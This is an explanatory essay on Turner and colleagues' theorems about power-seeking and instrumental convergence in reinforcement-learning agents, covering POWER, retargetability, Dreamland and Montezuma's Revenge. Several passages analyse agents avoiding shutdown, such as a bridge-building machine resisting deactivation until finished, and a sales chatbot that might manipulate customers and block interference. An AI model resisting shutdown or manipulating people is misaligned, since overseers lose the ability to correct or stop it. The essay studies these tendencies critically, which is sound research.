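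Like empowerment, POWER can overrate useless options if its reward functions are badly chosen. Suppose one control panel has ten switches that affect nothing anyone wants, and another has two buttons that each achieve a different goal. The switches give ten bits of empowerment and the buttons give one. If every combination of switches counts as a separate state with its own random reward, the switch panel also has higher POWER, at 1,024/1,025 against 2/3. If the reward functions ignore the switches, its POWER drops to 1/2. Empowerment can't be corrected this way because its definition doesn't include goals.

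### Agents that cannot find the best policy

POWER is defined for an agent that follows an optimal policy for whatever reward function it has. Turner and colleagues point out that this can give strange results. One policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery, since you can't know which policy that is.

The paper illustrates the problem with an agent whose number of possible actions is more than ten billion digits long. Half of the actions take it left and half take it right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will practically never discover the third or fourth state.

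Their variant of POWER replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows for each reward function. The agent's score at the starting point then depends on what it has learned. With uniform rewards and γ close to 1, the values are:

| What the agent knows | Final states it can choose | POWER at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | None | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 3 | 3/4 |
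| Everything | 5 | 5/6 |

The two versions can also differ on which side gives the agent more power. Under the original measure, the right side has a POWER of 3/4 and the left side 2/3. An agent that doesn't know the rare actions can reach only one final state on the right, so under the variant the right side scores 1/2 and the agent gains more power by going left. The variant is more realistic, but it requires knowing what the agent would do with each goal, which the original measure assumes.

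### Whether power is useful by definition

Gallow's point about power that is useful by definition seems to apply here, since POWER is an average of how well an agent can do. One form of the claim is true by definition. If someone could place an agent in any state before learning its reward function, choosing the state with the most POWER would give the agent the best results on average, leaving aside the reward for the starting state itself. But the definition doesn't guarantee that an agent that already has a goal and a starting position will usually head for states with high POWER.

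Turner's follow-up post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, uses an example about careers to show that the option with more POWER can be optimal less often. Someone can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. They can also go to college after trade school. Suppose that only the careers carry rewards, each a random number between 0 and 1, and that γ is close to 1. Someone at trade school can still reach all three careers, so its POWER is 3/4. Someone at college can reach only two, so its POWER is 2/3. But each career has a one-in-three chance of being the best, and anyone whose best career requires college should go there directly. Going to college first is therefore optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, and going to trade school first for only one-third.

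In the paper, Turner and colleagues give an example in which the action that leads to more POWER is less likely to be optimal. An agent can go north to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or northeast to one with a POWER of 2/3. Going north is optimal with probability 1/3 and going northeast with probability 2/3, because north is a detour for most goals.

The two measures disagree because POWER also counts the value an agent can still get after a first step that isn't the best one. Someone who wants a career that requires college loses only one step by going to trade school first, which at γ = 0.99 reduces the value by one percent. Trade school is therefore a close second for two-thirds of reward functions, which raises its average without making it the best first step for them. With more discounting, the detour loses more value. At γ = 0.9 trade school still has slightly more POWER than college,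 at 0.70 against 0.67, but below about γ = 0.82 college has more.

### Turner's correction

The original version of Turner's 2019 post claimed without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power. An early version of the paper concluded that the far-sighted optimal policies of most reinforcement-learning agents acting in the real world "are malign". Both claims relied on a theorem about how much different paths contribute to the POWER of the agent's starting state.

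In the careers example, the starting point has a POWER of 3/4. Each career is best one-third of the time, with an average reward of 3/4 when it is, so each contributes 1/4. Together, the two careers that require college contribute 1/2, twice as much as the third. The theorem for uniform rewards is that a set of paths that contributes more than 2K times as much POWER as another is more than K times as likely to be optimal. The factor of 2 allows for differences in the paths' average reward when they are optimal, which lies between 1/2 and 1.

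The theorem is correct, but a path's contribution is its probability of being optimal multiplied by its average reward when it is optimal, so a large contribution partly reflects a high probability of being optimal by definition. The theorem also doesn't concern the POWER of the states along the path. In this example, the college route contributes more even though trade school has more POWER.

Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out the mistake, and Turner amended the post and wrote the follow-up. Turner still wondered whether some other argument would show that optimal policies always tend towards states with more control over the future. They don't, and the reason doesn't depend on how one measures power. Turner describes an environment where the agent can take a path with no further choices or a path with one more choice. If rewards follow a particular distribution that favours high values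 and γ is 0.12, the path without choices is optimal for about 91 percent of reward functions. Turner then rewrote the post to claim only that power-seeking tends to be optimal under certain conditions, which the paper's theorems specify.

In May 2023, Turner added a warning that the post was "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. This time Turner had no complaint about the definition of POWER or the proofs, but thought the post gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

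## The theorems for optimal policies in finite environments

Optimal policies don't always lead towards more power, so a theorem has to specify the environments in which they tend to. Turner and colleagues do this in the NeurIPS 2021 version of their paper. Their results share one argument. If everything the agent could do after one choice has an exact counterpart after another choice, which may also offer more, then the goals that favor the first set of options can't outnumber those that favor the second.

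### Options as visit distributions

Turner and colleagues explain their results with an eight-state environment, which contains the three regions whose POWER they compared. The agent begins at Start and can never return there.

| Present state | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| Start | Left hall, Right hall, Off |
| Off | Off |
| Left hall | L1, L2 |
| L1 | L1, L2 |
| L2 | L1 |
| Right hall | R1, R2 |
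| R1 | R1, R2 |
| R2 | R1, R2 |

The only difference between the two sides is that the agent can stay in R2 but has to leave L2 after one step. With uniform random rewards and γ = 0.9, L1 has a POWER of 0.59, as calculated earlier for the corridor, and R1 has a POWER of 0.67, the same as two rooms where the agent can stay.

To compare options exactly, Turner and colleagues use *visit distributions*. A visit distribution lists how often a policy takes the agent to each state, counting a visit t steps ahead as γᵗ of a visit. For policy π from state s, the entry for state x is

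f(x) = the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, … of γᵗ × (probability that the agent is in x at step t).

The policy's value is then the sum of f(x) × R(x) over all states. Two policies with the same visit distribution therefore have the same value for every reward function. The set F(s) of visit distributions that the agent can produce from s contains everything about its options that matters to its choice.

| Starting state | What the agent does | Discounted visits at γ = 0.9 |
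|---|---|---|
| Off | Stays | 10 to Off |
| L1 | Stays | 10 to L1 |
| L1 | Alternates with L2 | 5.26 to L1, 4.74 to L2 |
| R1 | Stays | 10 to R1 |
| R1 | Alternates with R2 | 5.26 to R1, 4.74 to R2 |
| R1 | Moves to R2 and stays | 1 to R1, 9 to R2 |

If we exchange L1 with R1 and L2 with R2, both visit distributions that start from L1 become visit distributions that start from R1. Turner and colleagues say that F(s) *contains a copy of* F(s′) when exchanging some pairs of states, and leaving the rest alone, turns every member of F(s′) into a member of F(s). So F(R1) contains a copy of F(L1). It also contains the option of moving to R2 and staying there, which has no counterpart in F(L1).

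Some options, such as alternating between R1 and R2, are not uniquely best under any reward function. Turner and colleagues call these options dominated and write F_nd(s) for the set that remains after removing them. Alternating between L1 and L2 isn't dominated, because it is the best available policy when L2 has a high enough reward.

### States with more options have more POWER

Proposition 6.6 in the paper is:

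If F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥ POWER(s′, γ) for most goals, at every γ from 0 to 1.

"For most goals" has the orbit meaning, so in every orbit, s has more POWER than s′ for at least as many members as the reverse. The members can be single reward functions or probability distributions over them. For a single reward function, POWER is the best average reward the agent can get from its next step onwards, with later steps weighted by γ.

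The proof depends on how a goal changes when we exchange the rewards of the paired states. For example, one goal assigns rewards of 6 to L1, 9 to L2, 2 to R1 and 7 to R2, with γ = 0.9. The agent's best policy from L1 is to alternate between L1 and L2, which gives an average of 7.58. Its best policy from R1 is to move to R2 and stay there, which gives an average of 7, so this goal favors L1. After the exchange, the rewards are 2 for L1, 7 for L2, 6 for R1 and 9 for R2.

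| | Best average from L1 | Best average from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original goal | 7.58 | 7.00 |
| Goal after the exchange | 4.63 | 9.00 |

The new goal favors R1, and this is no accident of the numbers. Everything the agent could do from L1 under the original goal has a counterpart from R1 under the new one, with the same rewards in the same order. So the new best from R1 is at least as high as the old best from L1. By the same reasoning, the new best from L1 is no higher than the old best from R1. If the original goal favors L1, we get the chain

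new best from L1 ≤ old best from R1 < old best from L1 ≤ new best from R1.

In the example, this is 4.63 ≤ 7 < 7.58 ≤ 9. Exchanging the rewards therefore turns every goal that favors L1 into one that favors R1. As in the count for Pac-Man's fruits, each goal that favors L1 has its own partner in the same orbit, so goals that favor L1 can't be the majority.

The reverse need not hold. A goal that assigns 10 to L2, 9 to R2 and 0 to both other rooms gives a best average of 5.26 from L1 and 9 from R1. After the exchange, the averages are 4.74 and 10. R1 has the higher average under both goals because only R2 lets the agent stay. The second part of Proposition 6.6 covers this situation. If F_nd(s) contains something outside the copy, the claim with s and s′ reversed is false for γ strictly between 0 and 1.

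When every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, exchanging states doesn't change the joint distribution of rewards. Its orbit therefore has only one member, so a result that holds for most of the orbit must hold for that member, and s must have at least as much POWER as s′. This is why the POWER of two rooms to stay in was at least as high as the corridor's at every discount rate.

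Turner and colleagues warn against chaining such comparisons. For most goals Off has no more POWER than L1, and for most goals L1 has no more than R1. The two majorities may not contain the same goals, so it doesn't follow that both comparisons hold together for most goals.

### Keeping options open

Proposition 6.9 applies the same argument to actions. Let F(s | a) be the visit distributions the agent can produce from s if it takes action a there, and suppose that F(s | a) contains a copy of F(s | a′). The proposition has two parts, which hold at every discount rate:

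- If the agent can't return to s after taking a′, then for most goals a leads to at least as much POWER as a′, on average over the states each action might lead to.
- If the agent can reach the states that lie beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those actions at s (or an action with identical effects), then P(s, a, γ) ≥ P(s, a′, γ) for most goals, where P is the probability that the action is optimal.

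For a single reward function, P is 1 if some optimal policy takes the action and 0 if none does.

Exchanging the two halls as well as the paired rooms in the eight-state environment turns every plan that begins by going left into one that begins by going right. The agent can't come back to Start, and the only way into each side is through its own hall, so both parts apply. Going right therefore tends to lead to more POWER than going left and tends to be optimal. As another application, Turner and colleagues describe a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. They suggest that optimal policies will tend not to break the vase immediately, because breaking it strictly reduces what the robot can do later.

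The proposition doesn't apply to the choice between going left and switching off. An agent that switches off reaches its permanent state after one step, while an agent that goes left must pass through the hall first, so no exchange of states turns one plan into the other. Some orbits favor switching off. Suppose a goal gives 0 to one bad state and 1 to each of the other seven. Its orbit has eight members, one for each state that could be the bad one.

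| Bad state | Is going left optimal? | Is switching off optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Yes | No |
| Left hall | No | Yes |
| L1 | No | Yes |
| Any of the other five | Yes | Yes |

Shutting down is better than going left for two of these goals and worse for one, at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. Thorstad summarizes the paper as showing that going left ranks above shutting down for most goals at any discount rate, but that is false for this orbit. Turner and colleagues get a result about shutdown by changing what the agent maximizes.

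### Where agents end up

An agent that maximizes *average reward* cares only about its reward per step over an unlimited future. What it collects on the way to its long-run behavior makes no difference, so one bad step in a hall costs it nothing. The agent's options are then its *recurrent state distributions*, which give the share of time it spends in each state in the long run. From Start there are six:

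- all its time in Off, L1, R1 or R2
- half its time in L1 and half in L2
- half its time in R1 and half in R2, which is dominated

Proposition 6.12 is the counterpart of Proposition 6.6 for this case. If the recurrent distributions available from s contain a copy of the undominated ones available from s′, then at γ = 1 s has at least as much POWER for most goals. Theorem 6.13 concerns what is optimal. Let D and D′ be two sets of recurrent distributions that the agent can bring about from s. If

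- D contains a copy of D′, and
- no undominated recurrent distribution outside the two sets involves any state that they involve,

then P(D, average) ≥ P(D′, average) for most goals. Here P(D, average) is the probability that some member of D gives the highest average reward. If D also contains an undominated member outside the copy, the reverse claim is false.

We can check this by counting. The rewards of Start and the two halls don't affect the average, so it is enough to assign five values to Off, L1, L2, R1 and R2 in all 120 ways.

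| The five values | Right is best | Left is best | Off is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 7, 3, 2, 1 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 10, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 48 | 48 | 24 |

The differences come from goals that give L2 the value 10. The agent has to spend half its time in L1 to receive that value. With the first set of values, this is worthwhile only if L1 has the 7. Otherwise the average is below 7, and the agent does better to settle in whichever state has the 7. With the second set, it is always worthwhile, since the average is at least 6. Both results are consistent with the theorem. Right never does worse than left, and left never does worse than Off, but either comparison can be a tie.

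Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 hold at every discount rate, but few environments have the symmetries they need. Theorem 6.13 only requires a match between the places where the agent can settle, so it applies to many more environments. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can move freely among three similar rooms. Exchanging the room numbers turns each way of settling in one room into a way of settling in another, which gives the required match. They also describe forks, where two actions lead to separate sets of recurrent distributions and one set contains a copy of the other. The action that leads to the larger set tends to be optimal and to lead to more POWER. They think such forks are fairly common where actions are irreversible.

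### Shutdown and Pac-Man

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state. Suppose that from state s the agent can either reach state x and stay there or reach some other state and stay there. Then for most goals, ending up somewhere other than x is at least as likely to be optimal as staying in x forever. If the agent could also reach and stay in a third state, the reverse is false.

The corollary is about where the agent ends up and doesn't limit which states it passes through. For example, a robot could idle in the center of a room forever. The corollary implies that robots maximizing average reward tend not to do this, though they may still cross the center often.

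A terminal state is different because the agent can't leave it, so an agent that ends up elsewhere never entered it. If the model represents shutdown as a terminal state and the agent could settle in other states instead, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most goals. In the table above, staying on is best for 90 of 120 goals in one set and 96 of 120 in the other.

Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to the full game of Pac-Man, keeping its rules but not its score. If Pac-Man goes left, the ghost kills him as before, and the game enters a terminal "game over" state. If he goes the other way, he can still reach thousands of recurrent distributions that he could not reach after going left. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to go left, although most of them are nothing like the game's usual score.

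This result is about dying immediately. In the paper's version of the game, the "game over" state shows the final layout of the board, so different deaths can lead to different terminal states. Many of the outcomes that Pac-Man keeps open by going right are later deaths. A goal that gives the highest reward to one of those later "game over" screens counts as a goal for which Pac-Man avoids the ghost.

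Shutting down a machine is similar if the state includes its surroundings. "Off, with the bridge half built" and "off, with the bridge finished" are then different terminal states. A machine that prefers the second state to all others will resist shutdown only until it has finished the bridge, but this would still be a problem for someone who needs to stop it halfway. Turner and colleagues infer that designers might be unable to deactivate a misbehaving agent that maximizes average reward, because such agents would generally prevent deactivation if they physically could. That inference again needs an assumption about which goals are likely.

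The corollary compares one terminal state with everything else and guarantees only that the terminal state doesn't have the majority. Turner and colleagues ask whether a million different exchanges of states would guarantee a stronger tendency than one, but leave the question open. Turner and Tadepalli express how much stronger with a multiplier n, which was 1,000 in the version of Pac-Man with a thousand fruits.

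### What the conditions exclude

Each condition in these results supports a step in the argument, and small examples show what can happen without it.

**Average reward.** The goals with one bad state show why the shutdown result doesn't simply carry over to a very far-sighted agent. For an agent that maximizes average reward, going left and switching off are each better for one goal in that orbit, because a bad Left hall no longer matters. At γ = 0.999999, a bad hall still lowers the return by a single step's reward. Even a difference that small determines which action is optimal, so switching off has its two-to-one majority again. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously as γ approaches 1, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave to future work how the probability of being optimal at γ near 1 relates to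 the average-reward case.

The theorem requires the agent to have some control over where it settles; having many states on one side isn't enough. Suppose a machine can either switch off or stay on and drift at random among 1,000 states, spending equal time in each whatever it does. If a goal gives 0 to one state and 1 to all the others, switching off is best unless the state worth 0 is Off itself, so it is best for 1,000 of the 1,001 such goals. Staying on is best for 1,000 of the 1,001 goals that give 1 to one state and 0 to all the others. Neither option is therefore better for most goals in both sets. The theorem doesn't apply because staying on gives the machine only one recurrent distribution, spread over 1,000 states, and swapping states can't turn Off's distribution, which is concentrated on a single state, into that one.

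Milder randomness causes the same problem. Suppose that one percent of the time, a draft pushes a robot out of whatever room it is in. The robot can no longer spend all its time in any one room, so no room exactly matches Off. It still has nearly complete control, and most goals probably still favor staying on, but Corollary 6.14 no longer guarantees this. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes the similarity condition hard to meet, and they hope for future results about sets that are "almost similar". Random delays before the agent settles matter less. A sticky door on the way to a room can break the match between visit distributions that Proposition 6.9 needs, but it doesn't change the long-run shares of time, so Theorem 6.13 can still apply.

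**Separate futures.** Suppose a locked door closes off the right side of the eight-state environment, leaving Off, L1 and L2. Staying in L1 is a copy of staying in Off. Assign the values 5, 4 and 1 to the three states in all six ways. Staying in Off is best for three of these goals, staying in L1 for two, and alternating between L1 and L2 for one. Staying in L1 is best for fewer goals than staying in Off because alternating also uses L1. When L2 is worth 5, L1 4 and Off 1, alternating averages 4.5 and beats staying in L1. The second condition in Theorem 6.13 excludes this comparison. If D instead contains both staying in L1 and alternating, no option outside the two sets shares their states, and each set is best for three goals.

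Proposition 6.9 has a similar condition for actions. If a third door at Start led directly to R2, some goals that used to favor the Right hall would favor the third door instead, while goals that favor the left might not change. In the career example, going to trade school first gives more POWER but is a detour for most goals. This example doesn't meet the condition either, because someone at trade school can still go to college, so the two choices don't lead to separate sets of careers.

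These theorems assume full observability, meaning that the agent always knows which state it is in. Suppose that the agent can either switch off or go through one of two identical doors on the right, which lead to permanent rooms R1 and R2. The values 5, 4 and 1 can be assigned to Off, R1 and R2 in six ways, which gives six goals. If the agent can see which room is behind which door, it can choose the better room, so going right is best for four of the six goals. Now suppose that someone shuffles the rooms beforehand and the agent can't tell which is which. Going right then gives it each room with probability one half. If Off is worth 4, going right is worth only 3 on average, so Off is now best whenever it is worth 5 or 4. This makes Off best for four of the six goals, even though the map is the same.

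The theorems assume finitely many states. With infinitely many states, an orbit can contain infinitely many goals that favor the larger set and infinitely many that favor the smaller. Pairing each goal that favors the smaller set with one that favors the larger then proves little, because the reverse pairing is often possible too.

The proof assumes that the agent chooses optimally, because it compares the best results the agent can get. Adding options can't make the best result worse, but it can lead an agent that chooses badly to a worse result, just as extra doors in a building can lead someone to get lost. For an agent that doesn't choose optimally, the two outer steps in the chain of inequalities need another justification.

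These are sufficient conditions. An environment that violates one of them may still favor staying on for most goals, but showing this requires a separate proof.

### Dreamland in numbers

Even when every condition holds, the result depends on which states the model includes. The same theorems apply when Thorstad replaces Off with Dreamland, a closed network of harmless states. If the agent can also stay in each Dreamland state, three such states are enough for Proposition 6.9 to favor Dreamland over going right. One matches the Right hall and the other two match R1 and R2.

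Suppose that Dreamland has 20 states and that each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For an agent that maximizes average reward, the best option is then in Dreamland with a probability of about 87 percent. The probability would be 20/24, or 5/6, if the agent could stay in any of the four rooms outside Dreamland, but it can't stay in L2. If a single Off state replaced Dreamland, switching off would be best only about 24 percent of the time.

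One can accept that most goals in the model favor Dreamland and still deny Thorstad's claim that this would give designers an easy fix. Telling a machine about Dreamland doesn't change what it values. If its goal is to build bridges, all 20 kinds of sheep-counting are equally useless to it, and it will stay out. The fix works only on machines whose goals happen to favor particular Dreamland states. Designers who could reliably produce such goals could more simply produce goals that place a high value on being off.

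If goals treat the 20 Dreamland states alike, those states count as one, and the 87 percent falls back to 24 percent. Most goals then still favor staying on, provided that they distinguish between the rooms outside. Thorstad says that this response abandons the counting argument. That seems too strong, because one can still make a counting argument after adding a premise about which states goals distinguish. He is right that this premise can't be derived from the number of states.

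### Who decides what counts as a state

A related objection is that researchers can get whatever result they like by describing the same environment differently. Turner once accepted this but later rejected it in *MDPs are not subjective*. Turner considers the suggestion that the "game over" state after the red ghost catches Pac-Man might be five googolplex states that look alike to us. (A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.) Turner replies that the list of states isn't a matter of interpretation. A trained agent receives observations in one format, such as the set of possible game screens, and outputs actions in another. Those formats and the environment's responses determine the model, provided that the next observation depends only on the current observation and action. The suggestion about five googolplex states is therefore a claim about the agent's input format, and it is false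 in Pac-Man. Turner grants that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to die immediately, because dying would open up so many choices.

The post also appeared as *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, where a commenter named Adam objected that this only moves the subjective choice to an earlier stage, when someone picks the formats. For example, Pac-Man's designers could use three states, one for the start, one for the red ghost and one for living happily ever after. Going right would then keep no more options open than going left. He thought practical pressures would narrow the choice, because designers want enough states for the agent to perform well but few enough to keep the model simple, and the reasonable compromises probably give similar results about power.

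Turner answered that no single format has to be correct. To predict what a future agent will do, we list the formats its designers might use, consider which goals they might give it under each one, and apply the theorems to each case. Any uncertainty about the format is uncertainty about a fact. Adam also worried that testing a claim about the number of states would mean running an optimal agent to see whether it seeks power, which could be dangerous. Turner replied that we can test the claim using only the formats and the environment's behavior, without running an agent. He found it plausible that the choice of format would make little practical difference, but did not claim this.

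The comments include a case where the format makes a great difference. A chatbot trained to sell things might take as its state all the text that it and the customer have written so far. If this includes messages sent after the customer has closed the browser window, the chatbot can always add any text, and the customer can't reduce its options. With independent rewards for each state, POWER is then the same in every state, so no message raises or lowers it. The commenter who raised the case thought that a capable enough chatbot might still manipulate the customer, gain resources and stop anyone from interfering. Turner replied that most goals over the text give it no reason to, because nothing in this model can interrupt its output. If the model also included the outside world and the possibility of shutdown, the theorems would lead to a different conclusion.

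The commenter was thinking of a chatbot rewarded for the money customers pay, and manipulation could well be optimal for that goal. Turner was talking about most goals in the model. Both can be right, because a goal that designers would actually choose may be very unusual in its orbit. Much also depends on including the right facts in the state, since a theorem about the text alone can't rule out that a machine trained on sales will come to pursue money.

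Turner's reply answers the charge of arbitrariness well, because it explains what would make one list of states right and another wrong. It doesn't help against Thorstad's Dreamland, because designers would actually build the extra states rather than redescribe the old environment, and the agent could observe and choose among them. By Turner's rule those states count, just as five googolplex real "game over" states would, and most reward functions over the enlarged list favor entering Dreamland. To expect a real machine to stay out, Turner would have to add that its goal is unlikely to be a typical member of the orbit.

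## Decision-makers that are not optimal

The theorems for finite environments assume that the agent always finds the best policy for its goal. Turner and Tadepalli assume only that changing the agent's goal can redirect its choice from one set of outcomes to another. They call decision procedures with this property *retargetable*, and they prove that the same kind of majority result holds for them as for optimal ones.

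### Retargetability

Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. In the three-outcome Pac-Man example, A contains only death, and B contains the cherry and the apple. A decision procedure takes a *parameter* θ (theta) and produces an outcome in A or B with some probability. The parameter is usually a goal, meaning a list of values for the outcomes, but it can be anything that permutations can rearrange. In one of the paper's examples, it is a whole number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man dies only if the number is 1. A parameter *favors* A if it makes an outcome in A more likely than one in B.

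A procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if a single permutation turns every parameter that favors A into one that favors B. *Multiple retargetability* requires n permutations for each orbit, which must meet three conditions for all the parameters in the orbit that favor A:

1. Each permutation turns each of these parameters into one that favors B.
2. The new parameters all belong to the set of parameters under consideration.
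3. Two different permutations never produce the same new parameter, even from different starting points.

If a procedure meets these conditions, every orbit contains at least n times as many parameters that favor B as parameters that favor A (Theorem 3.6). Simple retargetability gives the same result with n = 1.

For the proof, suppose that k parameters in an orbit favor A. Each of the n permutations turns them into k distinct parameters, because a permutation can be undone and so never turns two parameters into the same one. These parameters favor B by condition 1 and are allowed by condition 2. By condition 3, no two permutations produce the same parameter, so at least n × k parameters favor B. In the example with the numbers 1 to 6, only 1 favors death, and exchanging it with each of the other five numbers gives n = 5.

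Condition 3 is easy to overlook. Turner and Tadepalli construct an odd rule for Pac-Man that depends on the order of the values of death, the cherry and the apple. It picks death if those values are 1-3-2, 2-1-3 or 3-2-1, and survival if they are 1-2-3, 2-3-1 or 3-1-2. Exchanging the first number with either the second or the third turns every death goal into a survival goal. The split is still three to three, rather than two to one for survival, because both exchanges produce the same three survival goals. For example, 3-1-2 comes from 1-3-2 by exchanging the first two numbers, and from 2-1-3 by exchanging the first and third.

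The theorem depends only on which set is more likely, not on how much more likely it is. Suppose an orbit has three parameters, one that makes death certain and two that each give Pac-Man a 51 percent chance of survival. Survival has its two-to-one majority, but if someone picked one of the three parameters at random, Pac-Man would die about 66 percent of the time.

### Rules that qualify and rules that do not

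The six goals that assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to Pac-Man's three outcomes show how different rules behave.

| Rule | Goals that favor death | Ties | Goals that favor survival | Retargetable from death to survival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best outcome | 2 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| Pick the worst outcome | 2 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| Pick an outcome at random | 0 | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| Always pick death | 6 | 0 | 0 | No |
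| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 | Yes |

The random rule qualifies trivially, because it survives with probability 2/3 whatever the goal. No goal makes it favor death, so no goal needs redirecting. A rule that always picked the cherry would qualify for the same reason. The word "retargetable" is misleading here, since neither rule responds to its goal. The rule that always picks death fails because no permutation changes its choice.

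Picking an outcome at random is also very different from moving at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first to driving to a randomly chosen destination and the second to turning the steering wheel at random. A Pac-Man that moved at random would probably run into a ghost early in the game, but one that picked a final state at random and knew how to reach it would usually have to stay alive to get there.

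The last rule in the table is a *satisficer*, an agent that settles for any outcome above some threshold. Such modest standards might give an agent less reason to avoid shutdown. With a threshold of 3, two outcomes are good enough under each goal. If death is one of them, the satisficer picks it half the time, which produces the four ties. Turner and Tadepalli write that two-thirds of the goals favor survival under every rule they tabulate, but only two of the six do for this satisficer. The theorem's inequality still holds because no goal favors death.

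Changing the threshold doesn't change the satisficer's average chance of picking death, which is exactly 1/3 across the six goals at all three thresholds. At a threshold of 7, only the best outcome is good enough, so the satisficer behaves like a maximizer. At a threshold of 0, it accepts every outcome and survives two-thirds of the time under every goal. With a thousand fruits, the average chance of picking death would be 1/1,001.

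### Why optimality was not needed

The proof for optimal agents compared the best results available before and after an exchange of rewards, but for other agents we can compare the probabilities of choosing each outcome. For example, a *Boltzmann-rational* agent with a "temperature" of 10 picks each outcome with a probability proportional to e^(value/10), where e is about 2.718. It is more likely to pick better outcomes but often picks worse ones. Suppose death has a value of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, and we then exchange the values of death and the cherry.

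| | Death | Cherry | Apple | Survival (cherry or apple) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original goal | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Goal after the exchange | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

The agent looks only at values, so the chances of death and the cherry change places along with their values. Picking the cherry is one way to survive, so survival is always at least as likely as the cherry. If the original goal favors death, we get

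new chance of death = old chance of cherry ≤ old chance of survival < old chance of death = new chance of cherry ≤ new chance of survival.

In the example, this is 0.31 ≤ 0.49 < 0.51 ≤ 0.69, so the new goal favors survival. The argument holds whether or not the agent chooses well.

Turner and Tadepalli prove this for every rule whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. This covers the maximizer, the minimizer, the satisficer, and an agent that draws a few options at random and takes the best. It also covers a *quantilizer* that picks at random from, say, the top tenth of its options, if all options start with equal weight. They conjecture that the result also holds for quantilizers with unequal starting weights, as long as every option in B starts with at least as much weight as every option in A.

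These results still need the symmetry between options. B must contain n copies of A, meaning that exchanging outcomes turns A into n separate parts of B. Having more options isn't enough. Suppose going left means certain death, while going right offers two gambles, one with a 70 percent chance of the cherry and a 30 percent chance of the apple, and the other with those chances reversed. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 9 and 0 to the three outcomes, and each is a different goal. For four of these goals, death is worth 9 or 10 and the better gamble is worth at most 7, so a maximizer picks death even though the right side has more options.

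Where the symmetry holds, more copies guarantee a larger majority, which the theorems for optimal policies did not establish. In the eight-state environment with the two halls, an agent that maximizes average reward can stay forever in Off, L1, R1 or R2. Staying in Off has three counterparts, so in every orbit at least three times as many goals favor ending up somewhere else as favor staying in Off. This matches the earlier counts for this environment, in which Off was best for at most a quarter of the goals.

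### A learner that has to discover its rewards

The rules so far require knowing the value of every outcome, but a learning agent has to discover these values. Turner and Tadepalli analyze a *bandit* problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several actions with unknown rewards. Their learner has 100 trials and five actions, each with a fixed reward. On most trials it takes the action that looks best so far, but with probability ε (epsilon) it explores by trying another. After training, it always takes the action it believes is best.

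If one action has the highest reward, the learner will find it unless it never tries that action. The paper's upper bound on the chance of that is (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, which is about 8 percent for ε = 0.1. So if the first action is best, the learner ends up choosing it at least 92 percent of the time. If the first and third actions swap rewards, the learner instead chooses the third at least 92 percent of the time. The same holds for swaps with each of the other actions, so the learner is retargetable from the first action to the other four with n = 4. The learner doesn't have to find the best action every time, as long as its usual choice changes when the rewards do.

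This can fail with too few trials, because a learner that never tries the third action will behave the same way whatever the reward for that action is.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The longest example in the paper is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects treasure. It is hard for reinforcement learning because the player must make many correct moves before earning any points. Turner and Tadepalli reason from the game's rules, a map of the first level and other researchers' published results, rather than training agents on it.

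At the start, the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. An agent that takes the action with the highest immediate reward is retargetable from going down to the other four actions, with n = 4, like the bandit learner. So at least four times as many reward functions make it do something else as make it go down.

The second analysis concerns leaving the first room. Suppose a reward function gives a value to every screen the game can display, and the agent maximizes the value of the screen it sees at step 1,000. The agent can reach some of these final screens without leaving the room (inside screens) and others only by leaving it (outside screens). Each permutation matches all the inside screens with a separate batch of outside screens, so the multiplier n is the number of outside screens divided by the number of inside screens, rounded down. If there were 50 inside screens and 1,230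 outside screens, n would be 24. Turner and Tadepalli don't count the actual screens, but the outside ones include many more rooms, scores and combinations of items, so n must be very large. An agent could also leave, come back and finish on an inside screen, so this count underestimates how common leaving is.

A more realistic reward function has only four weights, for the keys, swords, torches and amulets that the agent holds at the end. In the first room, the agent can get only a key. If a set of weights makes an ideal maximizer stay there, the key must be the reason, and swapping the key's weight with any of the other three gives the agent a reason to leave. These three swaps guarantee only n = 3. The enormous multiplier came from letting each screen's value vary independently. The count for sequences of lamp settings, in the example of the machine with a lamp, arose in a similar way.

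The result changes again when the decision-maker is a learning algorithm rather than an ideal maximizer. The basic form of DQN (short for deep Q-network), an algorithm from 2015, scored zero on this game, so it never picked up the first key. It received no reward during training and would have received none whatever the items were worth, so changing the four weights can't change what it learns. It stays in the first room for every choice of weights, so it isn't retargetable away from the room.

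An algorithm that could explore three more rooms would find a sword. If it stays in the first room because the key has more weight than the sword, swapping the two weights makes it leave to get the sword, which gives n = 1. Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm for games with rare rewards, explores much more of the temple, and Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be even more retargetable.

The argument about learners covers only weights that are positive and all different. If every item is worth zero, a learner gets no signal and tends to stay where it started. Permuting four zeros gives the same four zeros, so no permutation can turn these weights into ones that make the learner leave, and including them would break condition 1.

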